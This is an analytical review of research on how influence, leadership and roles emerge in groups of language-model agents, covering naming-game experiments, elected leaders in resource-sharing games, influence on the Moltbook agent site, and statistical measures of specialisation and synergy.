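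The Gemma groups start with each label at one-third. The weighted shares are 3.44/3 = 1.15, 3.19/3 = 1.06 and 2.52/3 = 0.84, and their average is 1.02. So the largest model's label grows at an initial rate of 4.3 percentage points per memory lifetime and the middle model's at 1.6, while the smallest model's shrinks at 5.9. The middle model's gain is temporary because the average rises as the leading label spreads, and the middle label's weighted share eventually falls below it.

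When only the largest and smallest Gemma models compete, the large model's label spreads if 3.44*x* is greater than 2.52(1 − *x*), where *x* is the label's share of the group's messages. The label therefore grows when its share is above 2.52/(3.44 + 2.52), or about 42%, and shrinks below that. At 45%, for example, the weighted shares are 1.55 and 1.39, so the large model's label grows even though most messages still contain the other one.

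The equation fits the experiments moderately well. For Gemma, the correlation between the predicted and actual change in each round was *r* = 0.65, so the equation accounts for about two-fifths of the variation. The correlations for Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 2.5 were 0.55 and 0.57. Some of the remaining variation is unavoidable, because the program picks the pairs at random and the agents choose their words partly at random. Within each of the three families, the assertion strengths also fell in the same order as the win rates.

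However, the researchers estimated *w* from the same runs that they used to test the equation, so the match shows that the equation is consistent with those runs but not that it can predict new ones. With the closed models, the same method could not distinguish the large model from the medium one, although the large one won more often. The formula for a single agent is also only approximate, since it gives a probability of 113% when *w* is 3.44 and one label fills 80% of the memory.

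A deeper problem is that the equation always gives a label the strength of the model that introduced it, but a large model that picks up a small model's label exaggerates it with the large model's greater strength. This matters most in the few runs that the smallest model won, where the energy fell in only 42% to 72% of rounds, depending on the family, compared with 88% to 91% when the largest model won.

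Minegishi and colleagues tried a version that uses the speaking agent's strength. It described those runs better but made all the valleys equally deep, so it no longer predicted a winner. The large model's advantage probably arises early, while most agents still have their own model's label in the majority.

A larger model also doesn't always have a higher assertion strength than a smaller one from another family. The smallest Gemma model has a higher *w* than the middle Qwen 3.5 model, which has 35 billion parameters. Someone who mixes models from different companies therefore can't tell from their sizes which one will prevail.

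### Committed minorities

A more extreme way to influence a group is to ignore everything the others say. In the naming game, an agent that always repeats the same label is called committed, and a small number of them can overturn an established convention. In the classic mathematical model in *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015), the threshold is about 10% of the group. Thompson, Szymanski and Lim (2014), in *Propensity and stickiness in the naming game*, found that above the threshold, the time needed to convert everyone grows only with the logarithm of the group's size. Below it, the time grows exponentially, so a large group effectively never changes.

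People seem to need a larger push. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes a 2018 experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues, in which ten groups of people first agreed on a name for a face. The researchers then added bots that insisted on another name. When bots made up less than 25% of a group, very few people switched to the bots' name.

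The share of committed agents needed to switch a group of language models varies widely. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested this with a game in which two agents choose a letter at the same time, gain 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they don't. Most agents remembered their last five encounters. The researchers started each group in full agreement on one of two letters, then added committed agents that always used the other. One group of 48 Llama 3 agents switched with a single committed agent, or 2% of the group. A group of Llama 2 agents switched only when 67% were committed.

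The threshold depended on both the model and the convention. Each model had a stronger letter, which its groups tended to settle on when they started with no convention, and a weaker one, which they gave up more easily. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter even with no committed agents.

That last result matters when looking for leaders, because a group of 48 that one insistent agent appears to convert may have been ready to change anyway. Researchers can check this by rerunning the experiment without that agent. In a reply to critics, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) also argue that the switches are evidence against the claim that models merely replay naming games from their training data, since agents following a script would ignore the minority.

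*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) found less extreme thresholds in a game with ten names. Nine of the models tested formed conventions that a minority could try to overturn. Seven of these conventions gave way to minorities of between 20% and 40%, and two held even against a minority of 40%.

These results are a rough test of the assertion strength explanation. If larger models stick more firmly to the majority's choice, converting them should take a larger minority. In the Qwen3 family, however, groups of the 32-billion-parameter model switched when the minority reached 20%, compared with 40% for the 14-billion model and 30% for the two smallest. This suggests that the link between size and firmness may not carry over to other versions of the game. It doesn't refute the explanation, because the games differ in their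 rewards and memory, and Bin Tareaf tested only a few minority sizes.

### How group size changes the outcome

A group can also settle on something that its members would not choose alone. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of up to about 10,000 agents, each group made up of copies of one model. Calling a model for every move would have cost too much. But each agent chose between two words and had a memory of five encounters, so it could be in only 1,365 states. The researchers measured each model's probability of choosing either word in every state, then used those probabilities to simulate the groups.

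The experiments used pairs of words with social meaning. GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups of them favoured "African", and larger groups did so more strongly. "African" won 59.9% of runs with three agents, 72.0% with ten, 98.1% with 100 and practically all with 1,000. A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

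A test of a single agent misses these tendencies because it measures only the agent's first choice, when its memory is empty. Flint Ashery and colleagues had already found that a preference can appear later. A Llama 3.1 agent's first choice between the letters Q and M was close to even. After it failed to match twice, first playing Q against M and then M against Q, it chose M 55% of the time. When the letters in that history were swapped, an unbiased agent would have chosen Q 55% of the time, but this one did so only 15% of the time. Over many encounters, such asymmetries push the whole group towards M.

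None of these agents was a leader, since all had the same habits. In a large enough group, the same word would have won no matter which agent used it first. Someone reading the log might still credit the first agent to use it with persuading the rest.

It is less clear whether the strongest model wins more reliably in larger groups. With a memory of 20, the largest Gemma model won 69% of runs in groups of three, 50% in groups of six, 53% in groups of 12 and 83% in groups of 24. These figures show no steady trend, and each comes from only 36 runs. But the largest model won most often at every combination of group size and memory length that Minegishi and colleagues tried.

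### From labels to real tasks

In real work, agents exchange arguments instead of single labels, many questions have better and worse answers, and agents' titles can matter. Each of these factors could strengthen or cancel a large model's advantage.

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, studied influence in 20-turn debates on controversial topics. They first had each model debate a copy of itself to see what its messages were like by the end. They then paired different models and measured how far each moved towards its partner's usual style and content, where 0 means no movement and 1 means ending up where the partner normally does. GPT-4.1 nano moved the most, at 0.67 on average, and Claude Haiku 4.5 the least, at 0.27. Every partner moved towards Haiku more than Haiku moved towards it, though the difference was very small for Qwen 3.5.

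A model can be a follower in one group and the main influence in another. Haiku, the smallest model in its family, lost 39 of its 48 contests with Opus in the naming game, but was the main influence in Ko and Geiping's experiments. These results are compatible, because Ko and Geiping never paired Haiku with a larger Claude model. The kind of influence also differed, since Haiku's partners picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself but may not have adopted its opinions.

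When a question has a correct answer, agents who know it may be only slightly more persuasive than those who don't. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) had groups of 32 agents exchange messages for eight rounds while answering two-option mathematics questions. The agents in each group ran on the same model but had seen solutions to different problems. On average, the groups became more accurate. In the equations fitted to the results, an agent gave 11% to 17% more weight to a friendly neighbour with the correct answer than to one with the wrong answer. On political statements, which had no correct answer, discussion moved groups to the political right for three of the four models.

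Resisting a wrong answer is also a different skill from persuading others. In the logic puzzles of *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash escaped a wrong consensus in 34.4% of cases, compared with 3.6% for the smaller Flash-Lite, so the stronger model was harder to sway, as in the naming game. But teammates corrected their mistakes less often when GPT-5-mini supplied the arguments (80%) than when the weaker GPT-4.1-mini did (93%). The paper's explanation is that weaker models can't judge how good an argument is.

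The naming game's usefulness as a guide may therefore depend on how easily agents can recognise a good argument. *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (2026) found that, across eight benchmarks, teams beat their strongest member by more when correct reasoning was easier to tell from incorrect reasoning (a rank correlation of 0.90). The naming game has no correct reasoning to recognise. Real discussions fall between these extremes, and a strong model does not always prevail in them. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that adding weaker agents to a debate could make the group less accurate, as agents abandoned correct answers.

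The game is most likely to predict what happens when agents have to agree on something arbitrary, such as a file format. Even then, its results may not carry over, because Minegishi and colleagues used equal numbers of each model, whereas developers often combine one expensive model with many cheap ones. By the paper's equation, a single Gemma 4 31B agent among nine of the smallest Gemma agents would start with 10% of the group's output, below the 42% it needs, so its label would die out. For the largest and smallest Qwen 3.5 models, the threshold is 7%, so two large agents in a group of 24 would be enough to win. That threshold is probably too low, because two agents surrounded by another label would soon have it in their own memories and start to amplify it. Developers could cheaply test their own case by running the game with the mix of models they plan to use.

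## Who gains influence in long-running groups

In the naming game, the larger models' labels spread because their agents kept repeating them. In a group that works together for longer, an agent might also gain influence from its track record. Suppose one of the agents planning an app proposes a database design, and the others adopt it. The harness saves the decision in shared memory under that agent's name. When another database question comes up, the others read the entry and ask the same agent, which gives it another chance to make a proposal they adopt.

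Researchers have tested some of these links separately. The naming game shows that one model's choices can spread through a group, and Anthropic's experiment with scripted scouts shows that an agent can learn from past reports whom to trust. There is much less evidence that a group keeps returning to members who were right before, or that this gives those members lasting influence. An experimenter could test this by changing the name on a stored decision and seeing which agent the others ask next.

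### Proposals and authority in a simulated society

*Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* simulated societies of 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents for 30 rounds, long enough for influence to build up. Each society had two families of six and six agents without relatives. The agents produced and consumed three resources, and an agent's welfare depended on whichever one it had least of relative to its preferences. In one setting, all agents began equally skilled at producing all three. In the other, each family had an advantage in a different resource, and the agents without relatives had an advantage in the third.

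At the start of each round, an algorithm sorted the agents into communities, tending to group those that rated each other as close. Members made short speeches. Each then proposed how to divide its own labour between the resources, and could suggest how up to three others should divide theirs. The suggestions were not binding. After every agent had made its final choice, the community pooled its output and shared it according to the members' preferences. The agents then updated their opinions of one another.

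The paper measures an agent's decision authority by comparing what it proposed to others with what they went on to do:

authority = 1 / [(1 + 1/*n*) Σ ‖*p* − *a*‖²]

Here *n* is the number of proposals the agent made to others, *p* is a proposed division of labour and *a* is the division the other agent chose. The formula sums the squared gaps between *p* and *a*, and closer matches give a higher score. An agent that made no proposals to others scores 0.

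Regressions then estimate how authority varied with several characteristics at once. All the measures below except family membership are standardised. A coefficient of 0.820 for proposals therefore means an agent one standard deviation above average in proposals had 0.82 standard deviations more authority than an average one, other things being equal.

| Characteristic | Equal skills | Different skills |
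|---|---|---|
| Number of others it made proposals to | 0.820 | 0.780 |
| Complexity of its speeches | 0.046 | −0.005 |
| Welfare accumulated so far | 0.096 | 0.161 |
| Closeness to its community | 0.084 | −0.039 |
| Belonging to a family | −0.135 | 0.086 |

In the regression, only the coefficients for proposals are statistically significant. Adding proposals raised the share of variation explained from about 10% to about 70%. The paper concludes that authority comes from setting the agenda, and that talk, wealth and social identity matter little by comparison.

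Part of this correlation comes from the definition of authority, because an agent that makes no proposals scores zero on both measures. Among agents that do make proposals, the printed formula gives lower authority to those that make more, unless their proposals also fit better. For example, if every proposal misses by the same squared distance *d*, an agent with one proposal scores 1/(2*d*) and an agent with three scores 1/(4*d*). The strong positive correlation may therefore mostly reflect the difference between agents that proposed something and agents that proposed nothing.

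A close match also doesn't show that the proposal changed anyone's mind. The paper describes some agents as "Integrative Elders", which tend to speak late and turn what others have discussed into a concrete plan. Such an agent could score highly by proposing what everyone was about to do anyway. Because agents also propose a division for themselves, researchers could check whether an agent abandoned its own plan for someone else's.

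The comparison with status is weaker still. "Closeness to its community" is the average rating an agent gives the other members, not how highly they regard it. Even a good measure of status might seem unimportant in this regression. If respected agents gain authority by making more proposals, status matters, but its effect disappears once the regression holds proposals constant. Something like this may have happened in the setting with equal skills. Before the regression included proposals, closeness went with authority much more strongly for family members than for other agents (an interaction of 0.603). Afterwards the estimate fell to 0.114, which could be due to chance. The paper's appendix warns against reading the results as causal. Randomly limiting how many proposals each agent may make would be a better test.

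An agent's past authority did not significantly predict its later authority in either setting, which is the most relevant result for whether authority accumulates. The paper calls authority durable because its distribution stayed unequal throughout the 30 rounds, but this could happen even if different agents took turns holding the most authority. The regressions also rest on 540 observations, the number that 18 agents produce in a single 30-round run, although the researchers ran each setting five times. A repeat with GPT-4o-mini does little to confirm the results, because a table comparing the models gives exactly the same figures for it as for DeepSeek-V3.

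The paper's score of 0.972 for the division of labour needs similar caution, because an agent can get a high score without specialising. The paper defines the score in two ways, as the cosine similarity between an agent's skills and its preferences, and as the cosine similarity between its skills and its labour. Under either definition, an agent with equal skills, equal preferences and equal time on all three resources would score a perfect 1.

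### Appointed and elected leaders

Experimenters can study leadership more directly by choosing a leader or asking the agents to choose one. In an early example, Guo, Huang and colleagues gave teams of three agents household jobs in a simulated home (*Embodied LLM Agents Learn to Cooperate in Organized Teams*, 2024). For example, to prepare afternoon tea, a team had to find items such as chocolate and juice and carry them to the coffee table. The agents ran on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, which are now old.

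In teams without a leader, many agents tried to lead. In a team that mixed GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo agents, about half of the cooperative behaviour consisted of attempts to change what another agent was doing, while fewer than 10% of messages asked for guidance. Appointing a leader in the prompt made GPT-3.5-turbo teams about 10% more efficient. GPT-4 teams improved by 5%, which could be due to chance. Mixed teams worked faster under a GPT-4 leader than under a GPT-3.5-turbo one.

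In another condition, GPT-4 agents held a new leader election about every nine steps, basing their votes on the latest 12 messages. They often voted for someone else. One agent chose a teammate because it had found an item the team needed, which is the kind of link between past success and influence that the loop requires. But Guo and colleagues usually couldn't tell whether a vote had a reason behind it.

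Teams with elections finished faster than teams with a fixed leader, but exchanged many more messages. The difference in speed is significant only in a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that elections won't make teams slower. Elections let agents choose their leader and also let the position rotate, so either change could have made teams faster. Picking a new leader at random every nine steps would show how much of the gain in speed came from rotation alone.

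In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), agents share a resource that they can destroy by taking too much. The stock holds at most 100 units. After each harvest, what remains multiplies by a random factor between 1 and 3, up to that limit. The simulation lasts six cycles but ends early if the stock falls below a minimum, such as five units. Eight agents can each take 6.25 units from a full stock and expect it to recover, because the remaining 50 units double on average.

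In groups with elections, four of the eight agents are candidates, and the designers give each one a personality. Altruistic candidates put the group's reward first, even when that reduces their own. Prosocial ones also aim to maximise the group's reward, individualistic ones pursue their own, and competitive ones want to do well while others do badly. Before every harvest, each candidate writes a policy, and the other four agents vote for one of the candidates. All eight then decide privately how much to take. The winner sees everyone's harvest, writes a report and opens the discussion.

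Across GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4% more in total than groups without leaders and survived 128.6% longer. Compared with the average group under a fixed leader, they harvested 16.7% more and survived about 35% longer. The results for eight GPT-4o agents with instructions to be truthful show what lies behind these averages:

| Leadership | Total harvest | Cycles survived, out of 6 |
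|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 |
| Elected, average | 179 | 4.5 |
| Fixed, average | 167 | 3.8 |
| Fixed prosocial | 221 | 5.8 |
| Fixed altruistic | 182 | 5.2 |
| Fixed individualistic | 165 | 3.2 |
| Fixed competitive | 101 | 1.1 |

A fixed prosocial leader did better than the average elected leader. Elections beat the average fixed leader only because that average includes the competitive leader, whose groups usually collapsed after one cycle. The other three fixed leaders averaged 189, compared with 179 for elected leaders. Faulkner and colleagues suggest that elections help a group avoid being stuck with a bad leader when nobody knows the candidates' characters beforehand.

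Groups that chose their own leader sometimes harvested more than groups with a fixed prosocial leader. Groups of 20 GPT-4.1 agents harvested 207 units when they chose a leader from one prosocial, two individualistic and one competitive candidate, compared with 173 under a fixed prosocial leader. Both kinds of group survived all six cycles, so the groups with the fixed leader were probably too cautious.

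The comparison with leaderless groups doesn't isolate the effect of leadership. Everyone in the leaderless groups had a neutral personality, while groups with elected leaders included candidates who might harvest very little whether or not they won. In groups with one altruistic, two prosocial and one individualistic candidate, the candidates took an average of about 4.2 units each, well below the sustainable 6.25. Low harvests by candidates can't explain the whole gain, since groups whose candidates averaged about seven units also outlasted the leaderless ones. But leaders also introduced a written policy, which might help a group even if no agent had written it. Giving leaderless groups the same policies would separate the effect of the policy from the effect of having a leader.

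### Winning votes and getting attention

Prosocial and altruistic candidates won most of the votes, while competitive ones often received none. Faulkner and colleagues also built a network from the discussions, linking agents whenever one mentioned another by name or nominated it to speak next. They then compared the candidates' centrality, a family of measures of a member's prominence in a network.

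Election winners did not stand out in the network. In groups with one candidate of each kind, prosocial candidates received an average of 82.6 mentions and nominations and competitive candidates received 63.4, a difference that could be due to chance. In groups with two individualistic candidates, those candidates scored higher than prosocial candidates on a measure that gives more weight to attention from prominent agents, although the prosocial candidate usually got the most votes. Faulkner and colleagues interpret this as a sign that losing candidates can still be "influential outsiders".

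Attention may not mean influence here, because praise and complaints both count as mentions. Competitive candidates took about 11 units per cycle in some of these groups, which gave the other agents good reason to mention them. Votes are better evidence of approval, but they don't show obedience, since each agent still chose its own harvest. Researchers could find out whom the group followed by checking whether agents changed their planned harvests after a particular candidate spoke.

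The designers also supplied the personalities and decided who could run for election. The elections show which candidates the voters preferred, but not whether a leader would have emerged without one.

### Unequal attention on Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote, and their scores add up to a reputation called karma. Nobody appoints site-wide leaders, so it is a natural place to look for de facto ones.

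Several studies of Moltbook found that a small share of agents accounts for much of the activity or attention. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) examined the platform's first three and a half days, when 6,159 agents posted or commented. Their activity had a Gini coefficient of 0.839, on a scale from 0, where everyone contributes equally, to 1, where one agent contributes everything. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) found that the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all interactions in a snapshot from 2 February. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) collected 1.3 million posts over 40 days and reported Gini coefficients of 0.779 for posts and 0.935 for karma.

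Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, concluded instead that Moltbook had no persistent core of influential agents. They built a separate network for each day up to 8 February and ranked agents by PageRank, which gives more weight to attention from prominent agents. The top ten's share of the total score fell sharply after the first few days and stayed low. They also identified each day's "supernodes", the few agents above the largest gap in the ranking, and found that these changed from day to day.

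These findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because they cover top groups of different sizes. The top 10% of agents in Hou and Ji's snapshot is about 1,740 agents, while Li and colleagues looked at ten or fewer. The top ten's share also fell partly because the number of active agents grew. Only 19 agents were active on 28 January, so the top ten had to hold at least 53% of the total score. By 4 February there were 23,262 active agents, and any ten would have held 0.04% if all agents had equal scores.

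Turnover among leaders can explain more of the difference. On a hypothetical site with 100 agents, ten agents receive nine comments each on a given day and the other 90 receive one each, so the top 10% gets half of the comments. If the same ten agents are on top for ten days, each ends up with 90 comments and everyone else with ten. If a different ten take over each day, every agent ends up with 18. Comments are equally concentrated each day in both cases, so finding out whether anyone has kept an advantage requires tracking individual agents across days.

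A cumulative score can stay high after an agent has lost its influence. On Moltbook, only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments had received a downvote, so an agent that was popular for one day keeps nearly all the karma it earned, even if nobody reads it again. Older accounts have also had more time to collect karma. The high Gini coefficient for karma shows that rewards were unequal over the whole period, but it doesn't show that the same agents were on top throughout.

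Li and colleagues' evidence of turnover has limits too. An agent can stop being a supernode because the largest gap moves elsewhere in the ranking, even if its own score hardly changes. Their data also cover less than two weeks, during which the site was growing rapidly, so a stable core may have formed later. Coverage also differs greatly between the datasets, as Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 2.2 million comments on the busiest day, more than the 1.8 million Li and colleagues collected in total.

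### Being heard and being followed

The agents that wrote the most did not attract a matching amount of attention. In Li and colleagues' data, the ten most active commenters wrote about 42% of all comments, but the ten agents that received the most comments got only about 2% of the total. The account EnronEnjoyer, which would have seemed like the leading voice on the site if judged by message count, wrote 166,624 comments and received 3,021.

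Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, also found only a weak link between activity and popularity. In a sample of 3,050 posts, an agent's number of followers correlated at 0.25 with its number of posts and at 0.43 with its karma. Ting and colleagues interpret the correlation with karma as a sign that agents follow those with a reputation for reliability. But a popular agent gains both followers and karma, so the two could correlate even if agents never judged reliability. They also describe an "elite core" that drives behaviour on the site. Their evidence is that a few agents had much higher centrality in the network than the rest, but they did not measure how those agents affected what others did.

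Li and colleagues looked for such effects by comparing the 20 or so posts an agent wrote before commenting on someone else's post with those it wrote afterwards. If the other post had influenced the agent, its own writing should have moved closer to that post in meaning. On average it did not move, and the results were much the same when the researchers substituted random posts from the same day. Agents also did not shift towards the kinds of posts that had earned them the most upvotes. This measure would miss other kinds of influence, such as an agent persuading others to install a tool without changing what they wrote about.

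Li and colleagues then asked the agents directly, in 45 posts inviting recommendations of influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received any comments, and only one received valid references, which did not agree with each other. This is weak evidence that agents had no favourites, because most of the posts got no comments. It does suggest that Moltbook lacked a shared record of who mattered, which is one of the things lasting influence would need.

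Individual agents may not have kept such a record either. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe them as having no persistent memory between sessions, although Li and colleagues list memory among their features. The agents also had few repeated exchanges to remember. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of those who started a discussion never returned to it, and that only 3.3% of interactions were reciprocal. Holtz found more reciprocity in the first days, at about 20% of reply links, but 93.5% of comments still received no reply.

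### The people behind the accounts

Moltbook's agents also had human owners, who had to verify them by email and with a post on X to register them. Owners could write their agents' instructions, so an account might gain influence because its owner kept improving the prompt or told it what to promote. For this reason, Hou and Ji describe the site as a "hybrid human–AI system".

The site also steered agents. Many ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent working in the background. After an owner installed the Moltbook add-on, the agent downloaded an instruction file from the site every 30 minutes and followed its checklist, which included reading the feed and perhaps posting or commenting. When the site changed this file after 1 March, daily posts halved. Advice to upvote good posts had little effect until it became an explicit step in the checklist. Whoever edited the file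 could change the behaviour of thousands of agents at once, and none of these studies shows any account doing that.

Shared instructions can also look like influence between agents. Thousands of accounts may start upvoting on the same day because an admired agent encouraged them, or because the checklist changed. Holtz found that 34.1% of early messages were exact duplicates, and that seven templates, some of them promoting a cryptocurrency, made up 16.1% of all messages. Agents may have copied these from one another, or a few owners may have posted them from many accounts. The public record isn't enough to tell which happened, but the owners' prompts and login records might be.

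An uncontrolled observation like this can still refute a general claim. Moltbook had tens of thousands of active agents and millions of comments, so if Li and colleagues are right about the turnover, large numbers and frequent contact are not enough to produce stable leaders within two weeks. It is harder to establish what else stable leaders require. Li and colleagues point to the absence of shared memory, but there was no second Moltbook with shared memory for comparison, and no one can rerun the site to see whether the same accounts would become popular again.

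The changes to the instruction file come closer to an experiment, because researchers can compare behaviour before and after each one. But every agent received the new version at about the same time, so other events that week could have contributed to the difference. Random assignment would avoid this. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment on a human platform in which a single upvote, given at random, made further upvotes 32% more likely. Repeating it on a site for agents would test whether unearned early approval leads to more approval there.

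## How to measure roles and find the leader

On Moltbook, the accounts that wrote the most were not the ones that received the most replies, so which accounts look like leaders depends on what is counted. Some measures of roles and influence need only a log, but they show only that agents behave differently. An experimenter can show that an agent affected the outcome by changing that agent and running the group again.

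### Comparing what agents do

An observer usually starts by sorting each agent's messages or actions into categories and working out how common each category is. El Kandoussi compared such profiles by cosine similarity, which treats each profile as an arrow and gives the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

cos(*a*, *b*) = Σ<sub>k</sub> *a*<sub>k</sub>*b*<sub>k</sub> / (√Σ<sub>k</sub> *a*<sub>k</sub>² × √Σ<sub>k</sub> *b*<sub>k</sub>²)

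Here *a*<sub>k</sub> and *b*<sub>k</sub> are the two agents' figures for category *k*. Suppose one agent spends 90% of its actions writing code and 10% testing it, and another does the reverse. The numerator is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 and the denominator is 0.82, so the similarity is about 0.22. Agents with the same proportions score 1, even if one of them does ten times as much work.

Mieczkowski and colleagues measured specialisation in their simulated kitchens with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It averages the agents' profiles into a single profile, *M*, and measures how far each agent is from that average:

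JSD = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>i</sub> *D*(*P*<sub>i</sub> ‖ *M*), where *D*(*P* ‖ *M*) = Σ<sub>k</sub> *P*(*k*) log₂[*P*(*k*)/*M*(*k*)]

*N* is the number of agents, and *P*<sub>i</sub>(*k*) is the share of agent *i*'s actions in category *k*. In the coding example, the average profile is half writing and half testing. The first agent's distance from it is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.763 − 0.232, or about 0.53 bits. The second agent's distance is the same, so the index is also 0.53. If both agents had the same profile, the index would be zero. The index is highest when the agents have no actions in common. This maximum is log₂ *N*, which is 1 for two agents and 3 for eight, so an observer should divide by it before comparing groups of different sizes.

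This measure is also called the Role Specialization Index, a name from *Socialized Learning and Emergent Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems* (Akin, Raman and colleagues, 2025). That study assigned one agent to plan and another to build, and the planner could not handle objects. The setup therefore partly ensured a high score, and the index doesn't distinguish assigned roles from emergent ones.

The score depends on which categories of work are counted. Mieczkowski and colleagues counted seven kinds of kitchen work, such as putting onions in the pot and serving soup. If they had counted only moving, waiting and handling objects, a cook and a waiter might have looked much alike. The score also ignores timing. If two agents swap jobs halfway through a project, they end up with equal shares of each job and the score is zero, even though they never did the same job at the same time.

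In a small sample, identical agents can appear specialised by chance. Suppose two identical agents each act once, choosing between two actions by coin toss. Half the time they choose differently and the index is 1; otherwise it is 0. The average is 0.5, almost as high as for the two specialists above. With ten actions each, the average falls to about 0.04. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) corrects for this when measuring the specialised subnetworks inside a single language model, known as experts. It simulates experts that have no speciality but handle the same amount of text, and subtracts their average score. For a group of agents, an observer could pool all the actions, reassign them at random, and recompute the index to see how high it gets by chance.

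### Testing whether differences last

A role has to last over time, so a single total isn't enough to identify one. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) tracked agents from round to round in a guessing game. Ten agents each choose a whole number from 0 to 50, and their choices must add up to a hidden target. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They can't communicate or see each other's guesses, and they don't know how many agents are playing.

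The game rewards agents for behaving differently from one another. If all ten always guess the same number as each other, their total is a multiple of ten, and they keep overshooting and undershooting any other target. To reach 173, for instance, seven agents could guess 17 and three could guess 18. Groups of people solve the game reliably by taking on different roles.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and told agents to keep guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The second added a persona, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third kept the personas and told agents to think about what the others might do.

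To look for roles, Riedl took each guess's distance from an equal share of the target and compared statistical models of this form:

*y*<sub>it</sub> = *β* + *u*<sub>t</sub> + *a*<sub>i</sub> + *b*<sub>i</sub>*t* + error

Here *y*<sub>it</sub> is agent *i*'s distance in round *t*, *β* is the overall average, and *u*<sub>t</sub> is the effect shared by all agents in that round. The simplest model has only *β* and *u*<sub>t</sub> as terms. Adding *a*<sub>i</sub> lets some agents guess consistently higher than others, and adding *b*<sub>i</sub>*t* lets them change at different speeds. If an agent-specific term improves the fit by more than chance would, the group counts as differentiated.

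With GPT-4.1, differentiation was more common with personas than with the plain prompt, and more common still with the instruction to think about others. It did not matter much which personas a group had. Repeats with other models gave these results, with the plain prompt first, then personas, then personas plus the instruction:

| Model | Groups with differentiated agents | Groups that found the target |
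|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86%, 92%, 80% | 11%, 14%, 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68%, 77%, 86% | 53%, 59%, 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 64%, 77%, 86% | 60%, 75%, 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 89%, 94%, 97% | 51%, 71%, 58% |

Most groups of the smallest model had differentiated agents, but few of those groups solved the task, so the differences were seldom useful. The high rates with the plain prompt also suggest that the test is easy to pass. A group counts as differentiated if either agent-specific term is significant, which could happen by chance in up to 10% of groups. An agent that happens to guess high early on may also keep guessing high because it later reads its own guesses. Riedl attributes the differences under the plain prompt to random noise and temporary drift.

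The third prompt makes it harder to call the resulting roles emergent, because it instructed agents to "consider what roles other agents might be playing" and to adjust their own guesses to complement the group. It didn't assign any agent a particular role, but it described the division of labour that Riedl was looking for.

### Testing whether roles fit together

Lasting differences between agents don't necessarily help the group, so Riedl looked for synergy, which is information that several agents provide together but not separately. Suppose two agents each toss a coin and a light comes on if the results differ. Seeing both coins is enough to know whether the light is on, but seeing only one doesn't help at all, so the pair provides one bit of synergy.

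The measure behind this is mutual information, written *I*(*A*; *B*), which is the number of bits by which knowing *A* reduces uncertainty about *B*. Riedl's "practical criterion" compares how well the whole group predicts its own next result with how well its members do:

*S* = *I*(*V*<sub>t</sub>; *V*<sub>t+1</sub>) − Σ<sub>k</sub> *I*(*X*<sub>k,t</sub>; *V*<sub>t+1</sub>)

*V*<sub>t</sub> is the group's total error in round *t*, and *X*<sub>k,t</sub> is agent *k*'s distance from an equal share. A positive score means the total contains predictive information beyond what the individual agents supply. But if ten agents carry the same information, the formula subtracts it ten times, so overlap between agents can hide real synergy.

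Riedl also used two measures for smaller sets of agents. Emergence capacity estimates, for each pair, how much of what the two agents do next is predictable only from both of them together. *I*<sub>3</sub> is the information that three agents jointly give about the group's next error. Subtracting the best pair's information from *I*<sub>3</sub> shows whether the third agent adds any.

Estimates of mutual information tend to be too high in short records. The practical criterion subtracts ten such estimates from another, so its score tends to be too low. To allow for such errors, Riedl compared each score with scores from shuffled data, in what is called a surrogate test. The identity shuffle swaps guesses among the agents within each round, which keeps every round's total but breaks the link between an agent and its habits. The timing shuffle rearranges short blocks of rounds, which breaks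 the timing but leaves each guess with the agent that made it. The identity shuffle should lower the score if agents have fixed roles, and the timing shuffle should lower it if they coordinate by reacting from one round to the next.

The instruction to think about others had its clearest effect on *I*<sub>3</sub>. After corrections for bias and time trends, *I*<sub>3</sub> was about zero with the plain prompt and with personas alone, but clearly positive with the instruction. Agents given the instruction differed more from one another and were more closely tied to the shared goal, but their groups' success rate did not differ significantly from that of the other GPT-4.1 groups. Groups with both synergy and overlapping information did tend to succeed more often. Riedl estimates that the instruction helped indirectly by raising synergy, but this estimate is not quite statistically significant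 (*p* = 0.053).

### Pooled evidence and a single group

With the practical criterion, only about 3.5% of the 600 groups had a *p*-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5% or so expected by chance if no group had any synergy. Yet the pooled test was significant, with *p* below 10⁻¹⁶.

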